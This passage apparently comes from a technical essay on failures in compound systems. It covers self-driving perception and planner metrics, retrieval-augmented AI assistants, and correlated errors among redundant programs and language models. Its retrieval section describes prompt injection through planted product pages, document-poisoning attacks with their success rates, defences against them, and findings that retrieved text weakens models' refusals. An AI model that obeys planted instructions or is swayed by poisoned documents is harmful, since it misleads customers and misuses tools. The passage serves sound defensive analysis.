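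Simulations support the idea that long gaps in detection do more damage than frequent short ones. In car-following tests in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the share of runs without a collision rose with the frequency of detection only up to about 75%, and the length of the gaps had a much larger effect. *PEM* (2023), which also models perception errors for virtual testing, makes the same point with two vehicles, one that the detector loses more often and another that it loses for longer at a time.

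Nascimento and colleagues compared scattered errors with lasting ones. In one set of runs, each cycle had a fixed chance of containing the error. In another, the same chance applied once, at the start, and the error either lasted for the whole run or never appeared. On average, the two designs put errors into about the same share of cycles. Scattered errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 2.3, and lasting ones by 3.9.

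A gap in perception can also cause errors after it ends. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports highway tests in which the perception system lost the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds and then detected it again. The controller treated it as a new object, much as Uber's software in Tempe discarded the pedestrian's history. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision.

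False objects can also persist. Kaul and colleagues found that one tracker kept a phantom object about 20 metres ahead of the car for 19 seconds. The car would never have braked harder than 1.6 m/s² in response, which is fairly gentle, but it would have slowed by 7.2 m/s in total.

### Scoring perception by its effect on the plan

The usual score for a detector is average precision. It combines precision, the share of reported objects that are real, with recall, the share of real objects that the detector reports. It gives a missed car in a distant car park the same weight as a missed car straight ahead.

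Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed measuring how much the detector's errors change the car's plan. They run one planner twice, first on the true objects and then on the detected ones, and compare the results. Their score, planning KL-divergence (PKL), is

PKL(*A*) = Σ_Δ D_KL( *p*(*x*_{t+Δ} | *o*\*) ‖ *p*(*x*_{t+Δ} | *A*(*s*)) ).

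Here *A* is the detector, *s* the sensor data and *o*\* the true objects, all up to the present time *t*. The planner outputs *p*, a probability for each position *x* that the car might occupy at a time Δ in the future, and the sum runs over the next few seconds. The Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D_KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ_x *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)),

is zero when the two distributions are the same. It grows as *Q* gives less probability to positions that are likely under *P*.

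This weights errors by how much they change the planner's output. Suppose that, given the true objects, the planner assigns a 90% probability to driving on and 10% to stopping. A phantom car directly ahead reverses those figures, giving a divergence of 1.76. A phantom car behind a fence changes them to 89% and 11%, giving a divergence of about 0.0005. Average precision would count one false detection in each case.

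For the planner, Philion and colleagues trained a neural network on 1.2 million vehicle trajectories from nuScenes, a dataset of street scenes from Boston and Singapore. They then deleted five vehicles from each scene, choosing them by distance or speed. PKL rose when the deleted vehicles were closer or faster, whereas the dataset's own detection score barely changed. They also picked 75 scenes in which the two scores differed on which of two sets of errors was worse, and asked online workers which set was more dangerous. Of 730 responses, 79% matched PKL. The survey measured what people find dangerous rather than what causes crashes, and some of the workers' comments suggested that they had misunderstood the task.

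PKL measures how far the plan changes, so an error that makes the car pass an obstacle on the left instead of the right scores badly even if both routes are safe. It also assumes that other road users do not react to the car over those few seconds. The score depends on the planner as much as on the detector. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which proposes another score of this type, warns that such scores are comparable only when they come from the same planner.

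*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) provides the strongest evidence against relying on these scores. The study ran each of 16 detectors in the same driving system in the CARLA simulator and counted collisions on 36 routes. Ignoring the sign, the correlation with the number of collisions was 0.90 for average precision and 0.77 for a planner-based score, the average distance between the paths planned from true and from detected objects. Average precision with extra weight on nearby objects had the highest correlation, 0.955. The study used a single planner and did not test PKL itself, but it shows that ordinary accuracy can be a good guide to which detectors will lead to fewer collisions, and that a simple correction for distance may capture much of what a planner-based score is meant to add.

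In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested three detectors with two planners. They ran each detector as released and again after adapting it to the test vehicle's cameras. Each simulated drive lasted 16 seconds and counted as a success if the car caused no collision, stayed on the road, obeyed the rules and did not stall.

| Objects given to the planner | Detector's average precision for vehicles | Success with PDM-Closed | Success with Diffusion Planner |
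|---|---|---|---|
| True objects | – | 89.7% | 56.8% |
| Detector A, as released | 0.029 | 71.4% | 48.0% |
| Detector A, adapted | 0.450 | 79.9% | 60.7% |
| Detector B, as released | 0.346 | 79.9% | 56.1% |
| Detector B, adapted | 0.446 | 80.5% | 58.0% |
| Detector C, as released | 0.204 | 76.3% | 59.4% |
| Detector C, adapted | 0.405 | 82.4% | 58.9% |

With PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, improving a detector helped every time, though the most accurate detector did not produce the most successful drives. With Diffusion Planner, a neural network, doubling the accuracy of detector C made no real difference. That planner did better with four of the six imperfect sets of detections than with the true objects. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the planner's own weaknesses limit its success. They give no margins of error, so gaps of a point or two may be noise. The other vehicles also replayed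 recorded paths without reacting to the car. Even so, multiplying a detector's accuracy by a planner's would not have predicted the results in the last column.

Pham Cong and colleagues use the planner's sensitivity while the car is driving, instead of for scoring afterwards. They insert an imaginary object *o* at many positions and check whether the planner's action π changes:

π(*S* ∪ {*o*}) ≠ π(*S*),

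where *S* is the set of objects detected so far. The system then re-examines at high resolution the places where an unseen object would change the action, along with the detections that the current action depends on. In CARLA, on 155 routes that required braking, preventable collisions occurred in 0.4% of runs with this method. The rate was 1.1% when the detector examined the whole image at that same high resolution, and 1.7% at an intermediate resolution. Only the difference from the intermediate resolution was statistically significant.

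### What a single label leaves out

A perception component often has information about how likely it is to be wrong, but the interface may discard it. According to *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* (2021), perception software typically passes on only its most likely estimate of each object's state. Prediction software likewise tends to use only each object's most likely class.

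Suppose the classifier gives a figure at the roadside a 55% probability of being a cyclist and 45% of being a pedestrian. Suppose also that a cyclist in that position would cross the car's path 5% of the time, and a pedestrian 50% of the time. If the interface passes on only "cyclist", the prediction model puts the chance of a crossing at 5%. If it passes on both probabilities, the prediction model can calculate

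0.55 × 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.50 ≈ 0.25.

The single label makes the risk look about one-fifth as large as the classifier's output implies. It also makes the prediction unstable. If the probability of "cyclist" falls from 52% to 48%, the label changes and the predicted chance of a crossing jumps from 5% to 50%. If the prediction used both probabilities, that chance would rise only from about 27% to 28%.

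*Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (2021) introduced HAICU, a prediction model that receives the classifier's probability for every class. It improved predictions when the classifier was wrong, without lowering overall accuracy. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes other designs that avoid the problem by feeding perception's internal features directly into prediction, or by removing steps such as tracking. Handling everything in one network leaves the uncertainty implicit, so engineers have more trouble examining its effects on later components.

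More accurate predictions do not necessarily lead to better driving. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) tests the same planner with two prediction models in nuPlan, a driving simulation in which other vehicles react. The models are nearly identical, except that HAICU receives class probabilities and Trajectron++ does not. When planning eight seconds ahead, the planner scored 0.79 with HAICU and 0.55 with Trajectron++ on a scale that combines progress, comfort and safety. At three seconds, the scores were closer (0.72 and 0.64).

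HAICU drove without the class probabilities that were supposed to give it an advantage, because nuPlan does not supply them. Its better score may come from having trained with them, or from something else about the trained model. A baseline that assumed every vehicle would hold its speed and direction scored 0.72 at eight seconds, well above Trajectron++. The experiment shows that the planner is sensitive to the predicted uncertainty, but not how much passing on class probabilities would improve driving.

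### When the probabilities are wrong

Probabilities help a planner only if they are *calibrated*, meaning that events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. In *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025) note that perception systems tend to be overconfident about rare events and unfamiliar inputs. They built a classifier for a real racing car that identifies the road layout ahead and can assign belief to a set of layouts without dividing it among them. For instance, its output can show that the road is either straight or bending left, with no basis for choosing between the two.

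The planner used by Shah and colleagues shows how overconfidence turns into risk. The prediction model gives each nearby vehicle an expected position μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the true position might scatter around it. The planner draws an ellipse,

(*y* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*y* − μ) ≤ β,

and chooses β so that the ellipse contains the vehicle's centre with a set probability. It then keeps the car clear of the ellipse, with an allowance for the size of both vehicles.

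For a probability of 95%, β is 5.99. If the prediction model is overconfident and the true positions scatter twice as widely as it reports, the ellipse contains the vehicle's centre with a probability of 1 − e^(−5.99/8), which is only about 53%. The planner then leaves far too small a margin, even though it has followed its rule exactly. If the model instead reports twice the true scatter, the ellipse is twice as wide as it needs to be, and the car may hesitate or stop where it could safely have driven on.

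Shah and colleagues multiplied the predicted covariances by factors from one quarter to five. Shrinking HAICU's covariances to a third raised its driving score from 0.73 to 0.77, a difference within the margin of error. The car made more progress but had a shorter time to collision with other vehicles. Multiplying the covariances by five lowered the score to 0.64, and the larger margins did not make the car measurably safer. The average time to collision was 2.0 seconds, compared with 3.2 seconds for the unaltered predictions. For Trajectron++, no factor raised the score above 0.58. Rescaling can correct a model that is consistently too cautious or too confident, but it cannot correct a predicted ellipse that is in the wrong place. In one right-turn scenario, Trajectron++ failed to predict that a nearby vehicle might turn, so the planner left no margin where that vehicle was about to go.

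## How retrieved material changes a decision

An AI assistant that retrieves documents usually has no second chance to catch a retrieval error, whereas a camera that misses a cyclist captures another image a tenth of a second later. If a shop's AI assistant receives last year's returns policy, nothing in the customer's question contradicts it, and the wrong reply will read just like a correct one.

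### What each step can pass on

Retrieval errors can begin when software splits documents into chunks. Suppose a store's policy allows returns within 30 days, and the next paragraph excludes shoes bought in a sale. If the split falls between the two paragraphs, a search can return the rule without its exception.

Software then stores the chunks' vectors in an index. Customers' questions normally have to go through the same embedding model as the chunks, because a vector's numbers have meaning only within the model that produced them. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a company where a scheduled job rebuilt the index with a newer embedding model while questions still went through the old one. Both models produce vectors of 1,536 numbers, so the software could compare them without raising an error. The average cosine similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.41, and the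 assistant answered from irrelevant documents for nine days, until a user complained.

The search gave no warning because a request for the *k* nearest chunks returns *k* chunks, however far away they are. Each embedding model worked as specified, but the interface between them relied on the false assumption that questions and documents shared one vector space.

An index can also go stale even if the software doesn't change. If the shop shortens its return window on Monday and rebuilds the index on Friday, the assistant quotes the old policy for four days. If the rebuild adds the new policy without deleting the old one, the search will probably return both, since the two texts are almost identical.

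A search that returns only the top five passages leaves out the one ranked sixth. Many systems therefore fetch more passages and add a reranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each passage and reorders the list. A reranker can move a passage from twentieth place to first, but it cannot recover one that the search never fetched. It scores passages by relevance, so it can still rank an outdated policy first.

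In the last step, the language model may ignore the chunks altogether. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), a Bloomberg study, tested models by telling them to answer only from the supplied documents and then giving them random Wikipedia paragraphs. A model that followed the instruction would have answered almost no questions correctly. Phi-3 Medium still got 28.8% right from memory, GPT-4o 2.9% and Llama-3-8B 0.3%. In the shop, a model that does this might quote a typical return window from its training data when the search fails to find the real one.

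### When the documents are wrong

Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGStress*, measured the opposite problem, in which a model follows documents it should have discounted. They turned about 14,000 multiple-choice exam questions into short reference articles and had a language model write 12 corrupted versions of each article. They tested five models on 700 of the questions, supplying five retrieved documents with each question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the "mixed" column, about 79% of the retrieved chunks were corrupted.

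| Model | No documents | Correct documents | Documents with wrong facts | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 99.7 | 74.7 | 95.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 99.4 | 52.2 | 82.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 50.4 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1 | 100.0 | 29.9 | 81.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 98.6 | 27.2 | 74.7 |

The five models scored nearly the same with correct documents, so a test on a clean document store would not help a developer choose between them. Every model did worse with wrong documents than with none. Testing without retrieval would also have been misleading, because Qwen beat Opus in that test but its score fell 53 points when it was given wrong documents, while Opus's fell four.

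Opus's advantage may not carry over to the shop. A model can check a false statement about anatomy against what it learned in training, but it never learned this shop's returns policy, so it has nothing to check the document against. The test articles were also unusually direct, since each restated an exam question along with its answer.

Yang and colleagues' finding that off-topic filler did little harm looks unreliable. Llama answered 94% of questions correctly on average with the filler but only 42% with no documents, so the supposed filler must often have revealed the answer.

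### Data and instructions in one stream

Wrong documents can get into a store by accident, but people can also plant them. Planted documents are easier to exploit because the model receives the system prompt, the chunks and the customer's question as one sequence of text. Developers can label the chunks as reference material, but the labels are part of the same text. Training makes the model likely to treat the chunks as labeled but doesn't guarantee it. In conventional database software, by contrast, a programmer can send the command and the customer's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command.

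A supplier's product page could contain a sentence addressed to an AI assistant, and the model might treat it as an instruction and call a refund tool. In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) trace many attacks on AI agents to this loss of separation between instructions and other text, whether the text comes from a user, a tool or another agent.

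An attacker who only wants the model to give a wrong answer can plant false text that contains no instructions. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) planted such texts in a store of 2.68 million documents. A planted text must rank high enough for the search to return it, and it must lead the model to the attacker's answer. With five planted texts per question, the attack succeeded on 97% of the questions in one dataset. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reduced the number to one text per question.

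Newer models remain vulnerable to a single planted text. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) compared five such attacks on eight models and three question sets. Success rates ranged from 40% to 99% for GPT-5.2 and from 29% to 91% for GPT-5.5, depending on the attack and the questions. The most effective attack differed between the two models, so a developer who tries only one attack could badly misjudge a model. The rates are probably somewhat too high, because the scoring counted any reply that contained the false answer as a success, even if the reply rejected it.

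### Defences that isolate the text

If one planted document can sway a model that reads five together, the developer can have the model read them separately. A defence called RobustRAG splits the passages into groups, gets an answer from each group and combines the answers by voting. A planted passage then influences only its own group's vote. In Zhurekbay and colleagues' tests, RobustRAG lowered the attacks' success rates against GPT-5.2 to between 8% and 37%.

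Separating the retrieved texts prevents a model from combining information across them. The shop's model needs both the 30-day rule and the customer's purchase date to refuse her return, so it cannot do so if it sees only one. Voting also fails if most of the retrieved texts are planted.

Another defence, AstuteRAG, has the model reconcile the passages with its own knowledge before it answers. It reduced attack success to between 4% and 12% with GPT-5.2, but the rate was between 31% and 77% with GPT-5-mini. A developer who switched to the smaller model to save money would lose most of the protection, even if the defence stayed the same.

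*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter against coordinated planting. Texts written to support the same falsehood tend to resemble one another, so the filter retrieves ten documents instead of five, groups the similar ones and removes the most suspicious group of at least three. With five planted texts per question, attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 0% to 13% of the time. The filter also removed up to 10% of the genuine documents. It would do nothing about a single planted text because of the minimum group size.

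Published results tend to overstate how well such filters work. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, reviewed 21 evaluations of defences and found that 12 gave no false-positive rate at the setting the defence would use in practice. A filter that blocks every document misses no attacks, so a detection rate means little without a false-positive rate. At least eight evaluations also used planted texts with a telltale feature left over from how researchers made them. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted only that feature, the search still returned 93% of the texts, but the share that one published filter missed rose from 19% to 76%. Jiao and colleagues tested partly on texts from the same source, so their figures also call for some caution.

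Jing and colleagues favour designs, such as CaMeL and other forms of privilege separation, that enforce separation through the system's structure rather than the prompt. In the shop, the model that reads product pages could have no access to the refund tool, and ordinary software could pass along only an order number in a fixed format. A hidden instruction would then be unable to reach the tool. However, if someone planted a false policy with a 90-day return window, the system could still repeat it to the customer, even while handling it strictly as data.

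### A safe model with safe documents

An and colleagues tested whether models that refuse harmful requests still refuse them when given a few encyclopaedia paragraphs in which nobody has planted anything. They used 11 models and 5,592 harmful questions. For each question, a keyword search fetched five paragraphs from English Wikipedia. Another model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether each response was unsafe.

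Eight of the 11 models became markedly less safe with retrieval. For Llama-3-8B, unsafe responses rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses for some of the models and splits the retrieval cases by whether any of the five documents contained harmful content.

| Model | No documents | Documents judged safe | Documents judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
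| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |

Unsafe documents made unsafe answers much more likely, but the retriever returned such documents for only 5.3% of the questions. As a result, 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe responses came with documents that the judges had rated safe. In a sample of these that An and colleagues read, some responses put harmless facts to harmful use, for example by turning a passage about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. In others, the model added harmful material from its own training, although it had been told to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training covers direct questions better than requests to summarise sources. Gemma's good result is less reassuring because it came from a model that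 was poor at using documents and also refused 22% of harmless questions.

The "safe documents" part of the finding is weaker than the rest. The study counted a document as unsafe only if both automated judges flagged it, so some of the "safe" documents may have contained part of a harmful answer. The instructions were also worded differently in the two settings, which may account for some of the increase.

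Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, separated these possibilities by choosing which documents the models received. They put 346 harmful questions to five small open models. With no documents, the models gave the correct harmful answer 6% to 26% of the time. When one of the documents contained the answer, the range was 41% to 91%. With documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, it was 4% to 19%, and with random documents it was 3% or less. When automated judges rated harmfulness instead of correctness, one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, gave clearly more harmful responses with on-topic documents than with none. On this evidence, safe documents can weaken a safe model's refusals, but for most models the larger danger is a document that contains the answer.

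*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) reports a more general effect. Its experiments gave eight open models real web pages, including pages that warned against the requested harmful act. Even these warnings raised the average harmfulness score of the models' answers by 25% compared with no retrieval. Scores ran from 1 to 5, so they captured partial compliance that a safe-or-unsafe label would miss. The prompts told the models to carry out the request "based on the content", which may have encouraged compliance. The models gave slightly more harmful answers when they fetched a page through a tool than when the same text was pasted in, with average scores of 2.66 and 2.47.

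Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, found that models refused less often once they could search Wikipedia or the web. On one set of harmful prompts, Gemma's refusals fell from 98% to 79% with Wikipedia, and GPT-4o-mini's from 96% to 85%. Yu and colleagues conclude that safety reminders in the prompt do not solve the problem, although their figures are more mixed. On the same set, a reminder raised Llama's refusals with Wikipedia from 86% to 97%, close to the 98% it had without Wikipedia, but lowered GPT-4o-mini's further, to 76%.

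Most of these models are small or a couple of years old, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely changed, so the rates may not hold for the best current models. But a developer cannot assume that a refusal rate measured without documents will stay the same when documents are added. The measured rate can be too high or too low. An and colleagues also found that adversarial prompts that had worked on Llama-3-8B alone mostly failed once the system added documents.

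### What 150 incidents can establish

The incident in which a company ran two embedding models for nine days is one of 150 that Paul and Nandy collected. They took 97 from the public records of open-source projects and 53 from unnamed companies. Every incident involved at least two interacting AI components, had a documented cause, and either affected users or caused an engineer to be called in.

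Failures began in retrieval in 38 incidents, in text generation in 31 and in tools in 29. Another 28 began in orchestration, the software that decides which step runs next, and 24 came from mismatched data formats and similar integration problems. Stale or mismatched indexes were the most common single cause, at about 11%. In 51% of incidents, the system passed its health checks while producing wrong output. Engineers took an average of 4.2 days to detect these silent failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

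The true average for silent failures is probably longer, because failures nobody has noticed have no incident reports. The category shares are also a poor guide to how often each failure happens in operation, since they depend on what developers chose to write up. Outsiders cannot check the private reports, which include the nine-day case.

Paul and Nandy then built a test system with six components: a query router, a retriever, a reranker, a language model, a tool executor and an orchestrator. They injected 23 faults, one for each type of failure in their classification, and ran each 100 times with and without various protections. Circuit breakers, which cut off a component after repeated errors, reduced the average number of components a failure reached from 3.8 to 0.4. Quality checks between components caught 73% of silent failures. Systems with three or more protections recovered in 8.4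 minutes on average, instead of 28.7.

Those recovery times are hard to reconcile with the incidents. If silent failures take days to detect, a test system that recovers in half an hour without the protections omits most of the delay. The researchers also chose both the faults and the remedies, and they acknowledge that one test system with a weak baseline cannot establish general rates. One of their checks requires retrieved documents to have an average similarity of at least 0.62. It would have caught the mismatched index, which scored 0.41, but would let through an outdated policy or a well-made planted text.

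Two of the incidents do not make technical sense as described. In one, a confidence threshold of 0.85 supposedly became 0.85000000000000001 after passing from a Python program to a TypeScript one and back, failed an exact equality test and made the system drop 23% of its results. Both languages normally store such numbers in double precision, where neighbouring values near 0.85 are about 10⁻¹⁶ apart. The two numbers differ by only 10⁻¹⁷, so the computer stores them as the same value and the test would succeed. A text comparison could have failed, but Paul and Nandy blame a loss of floating-point precision.

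The other is the study's opening example, in which answer quality fell for eleven days before anyone noticed. Paul and Nandy attribute this to an index rebuild that changed how the system normalised its vectors and so shifted the cosine similarities. Normalising a vector usually means rescaling its length, and cosine similarity ignores length:

cos(*aq*, *bd*) = cos(*q*, *d*) for any positive *a* and *b*.

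The explanation could work if the search used the plain dot product *q* · *d*, which depends on vector length. Errors like these make it unwise to rely on the study's percentages, but index mismatches are real, since anyone can reproduce one by encoding questions and documents with different models.

### Maps as retrieved information

A driverless car also retrieves stored information from a map. Its estimated position serves as the query, as the customer's question does. If that estimate is wrong, the car can retrieve an accurate description of the wrong stretch of road, much as a mismatched index returns well-written documents on the wrong subject. The map can also become outdated, for example when a crew moves a stop sign or closes a freeway lane.

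Unlike the shop's assistant, the car can compare what it retrieved with what its sensors detect. When the two disagree, the system needs some way to decide between them. Suppose the map shows a stop sign and the camera detects none. With invented figures, say that one in 1,000 mapped signs has gone since the last survey, and that the camera misses 2% of the signs that are there. The probability that the sign is still there is

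(0.999 × 0.02) / (0.999 × 0.02 + 0.001 × 1) ≈ 0.95,

so the car should trust the map. Now suppose the car is in a construction zone where crews have taken down 30% of the mapped signs. The same calculation gives

(0.7 × 0.02) / (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 1) ≈ 0.04,

and the camera is almost certainly right. The camera is equally accurate in both places, so its test score cannot settle which source to believe. The planner also needs to know how often that stretch of road changes, and how much worse it is to run a stop sign than to stop for one that has gone.

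A language model that retrieves two versions of a returns policy has to choose between them, usually with little information about which is current. The developer can help by attaching a date to every chunk. If the shop's tills enforce the return window, ordinary software can also check the retrieved policy against the current number of days in their database before the assistant replies.

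## When backup components fail together

A shop's AI system might check each returns policy it retrieves against the database its tills use. The check helps only if one source is right when the other is wrong. If an employee forgets to update either one after the policy changes, the two still match, and the customer is given last year's rule.

A system has *redundancy* when more than one component can do the same job, and *diversity* when those components do it in different ways. Designers add both so that the system can keep working if one component fails. In a *common-cause failure*, several components fail at once for the same reason, which can undo most of that protection.

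### What a few shared causes cost

Suppose a car has two perception channels, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any given hour. If the failures are independent, both channels fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours:

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000.

Now suppose that 5% of failures have a cause that disables both channels. Those failures alone occur once in 200,000 hours:

0.05 × 1/10,000 = 1/200,000.

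The pair now fails 500 times as often, although neither channel has become less reliable on its own. Shared causes would add as little to the pair's failure rate as coincidence does only if they accounted for one in 10,000 of each channel's failures.

Testing can hardly establish a share that small. Collecting 100 failures of the first channel would take about a million hours. Even if the second channel worked all 100 times, it could still fail in as many as 3% of the first channel's failures (at 95% confidence), or about once every 330,000 hours. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates required of life-critical software. They also consider the other arguments for independence too weak to treat it as an axiom.

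### Why separately built versions fail on the same inputs

Some shared causes of failure, such as a common power supply, are visible on a wiring diagram. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows that components can fail together without any such link, because some inputs are harder than others.

Suppose many people each write a program to the same specification. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the proportion of those programs that get it wrong, which measures how difficult the input is. A program picked at random then has an average failure rate of *p* = E[θ(*X*)], averaged over the inputs that occur in use.

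Pick a second program separately. On a particular input *x*, the chance that both fail is θ(*x*)², because the first pick has no influence on the second. Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ(*X*)²] = *p*² + Var(θ(*X*)).

The last step uses the definition of variance, the average of the squares minus the square of the average. The variance is zero only if all inputs that occur in practice are equally hard. Otherwise, multiplying the two failure rates underestimates the chance that both components fail.

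In each row of this table, a single version fails on 1% of inputs.

| Mix of inputs | Failure rate on easy inputs | Failure rate on hard inputs | Both versions fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally hard | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 90% easy, 10% hard | 0.1% | 9.1% | 0.083% |
| 99% easy, 1% hard | 0.5% | 50.5% | 0.26% |

In the second row, when one version fails, the input is probably hard, so the chance that the other version also fails rises from 1% to 8.3%. Adding versions and taking a majority vote doesn't always help, because a larger panel is more likely to reach the wrong answer on an input that more than half of the population gets wrong.

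Two versions can be less likely to fail together if they come from different populations, A and B, for which different inputs are hard. The probability that both fail is then *p*_A *p*_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B), and the covariance can be zero or negative. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) credits this extension to Littlewood and Miller. In their theory, well-chosen differences in method can reduce joint failures more than separate development alone.

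### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Nancy Leveson and John Knight tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program read simulated radar echoes and determined whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

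Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the programs had failed independently, we would expect about 127 joint failures, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code.

Programs from both universities shared faults, so being taught in the same class does not explain the result. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results when numbers are rounded. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero.

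Algirdas Avizienis, a founder of the multi-version approach, and three of his former students objected to the Knight and Leveson experiment. They argued that its versions were poor because classroom programmers had written them with no prescribed method and too little testing. In their own study of six programs, only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the six-program study had counted faults in the code and had never tested whether failures were independent. Two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson were defending their own work, but a NASA-led group that included one of the critics reached the same conclusion using 20 programs developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended.

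A stronger objection is that Knight and Leveson counted a three-program vote as failed whenever two programs were wrong, even if they were wrong in different ways and the voter could have detected the disagreement. They replied that by the critics' standard a program that always aborted would be perfectly reliable. That reply is fair for an interceptor, which has to launch when a missile arrives, but less convincing for a railway signal, which can keep trains apart by turning red when the programs disagree.

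Redundancy still helped in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for one program to 0.00004 for three programs voting, though it would have fallen to about 0.000001 if the programs had failed independently.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the screening tests. There were 429 inputs on which at least two of these 48 failed, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common shared mistake was to compute the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

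Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues consider strong evidence for the method. However, one program failed 10,469 times, accounting for more than half of all the failures, and the others averaged only 173. Much of the benefit therefore came from outvoting that program. The worst trios still failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of their members were wrong each time.

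### How often language models make the same mistake

If a developer uses one language model to back up another, the two need to make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas random choice would give 33%. On a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. This makes it harder to choose a backup, because developers would naturally pick two of the most accurate models available.

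Shared mistakes limit what a panel can add. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of φ, they carry about as much information as

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent judges. With nine judges and a measured φ of 0.39, *n* is about 2.2, and no number of extra judges with the same correlation could raise it above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicted fewer than one. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. Some of these "errors" are matters of opinion, since the correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, often on items that divided them.

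*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even less favourable result for voting. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting provided no way to tell which one.

Multiple-choice tests can hide questions that no model knows how to answer. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave a group of models 79 graduate-level science questions. When the questions were multiple-choice, at least one model got each of them right, probably because some model in a large group will guess correctly. Without the options, every model failed ten of the 79. Chen also found that all 67 models in a larger pool failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models would suggest.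 That count may be too high, because the automatic grader may have rejected correct answers to some of those problems. The best model scored only 84%, which is low for a current model on these problems.

Backup components seem more likely to fail together in unusual situations, which is when backups matter most. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. The programs failed together more often than chance would predict on ordinary inputs, and more so on edge cases such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When the same model wrote all five, the share was 24%.

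Choosing models for their differences helps a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups selected this way gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks, but the largest reduction was 4.3 per 100 questions.

### Separate camera and radar-lidar channels

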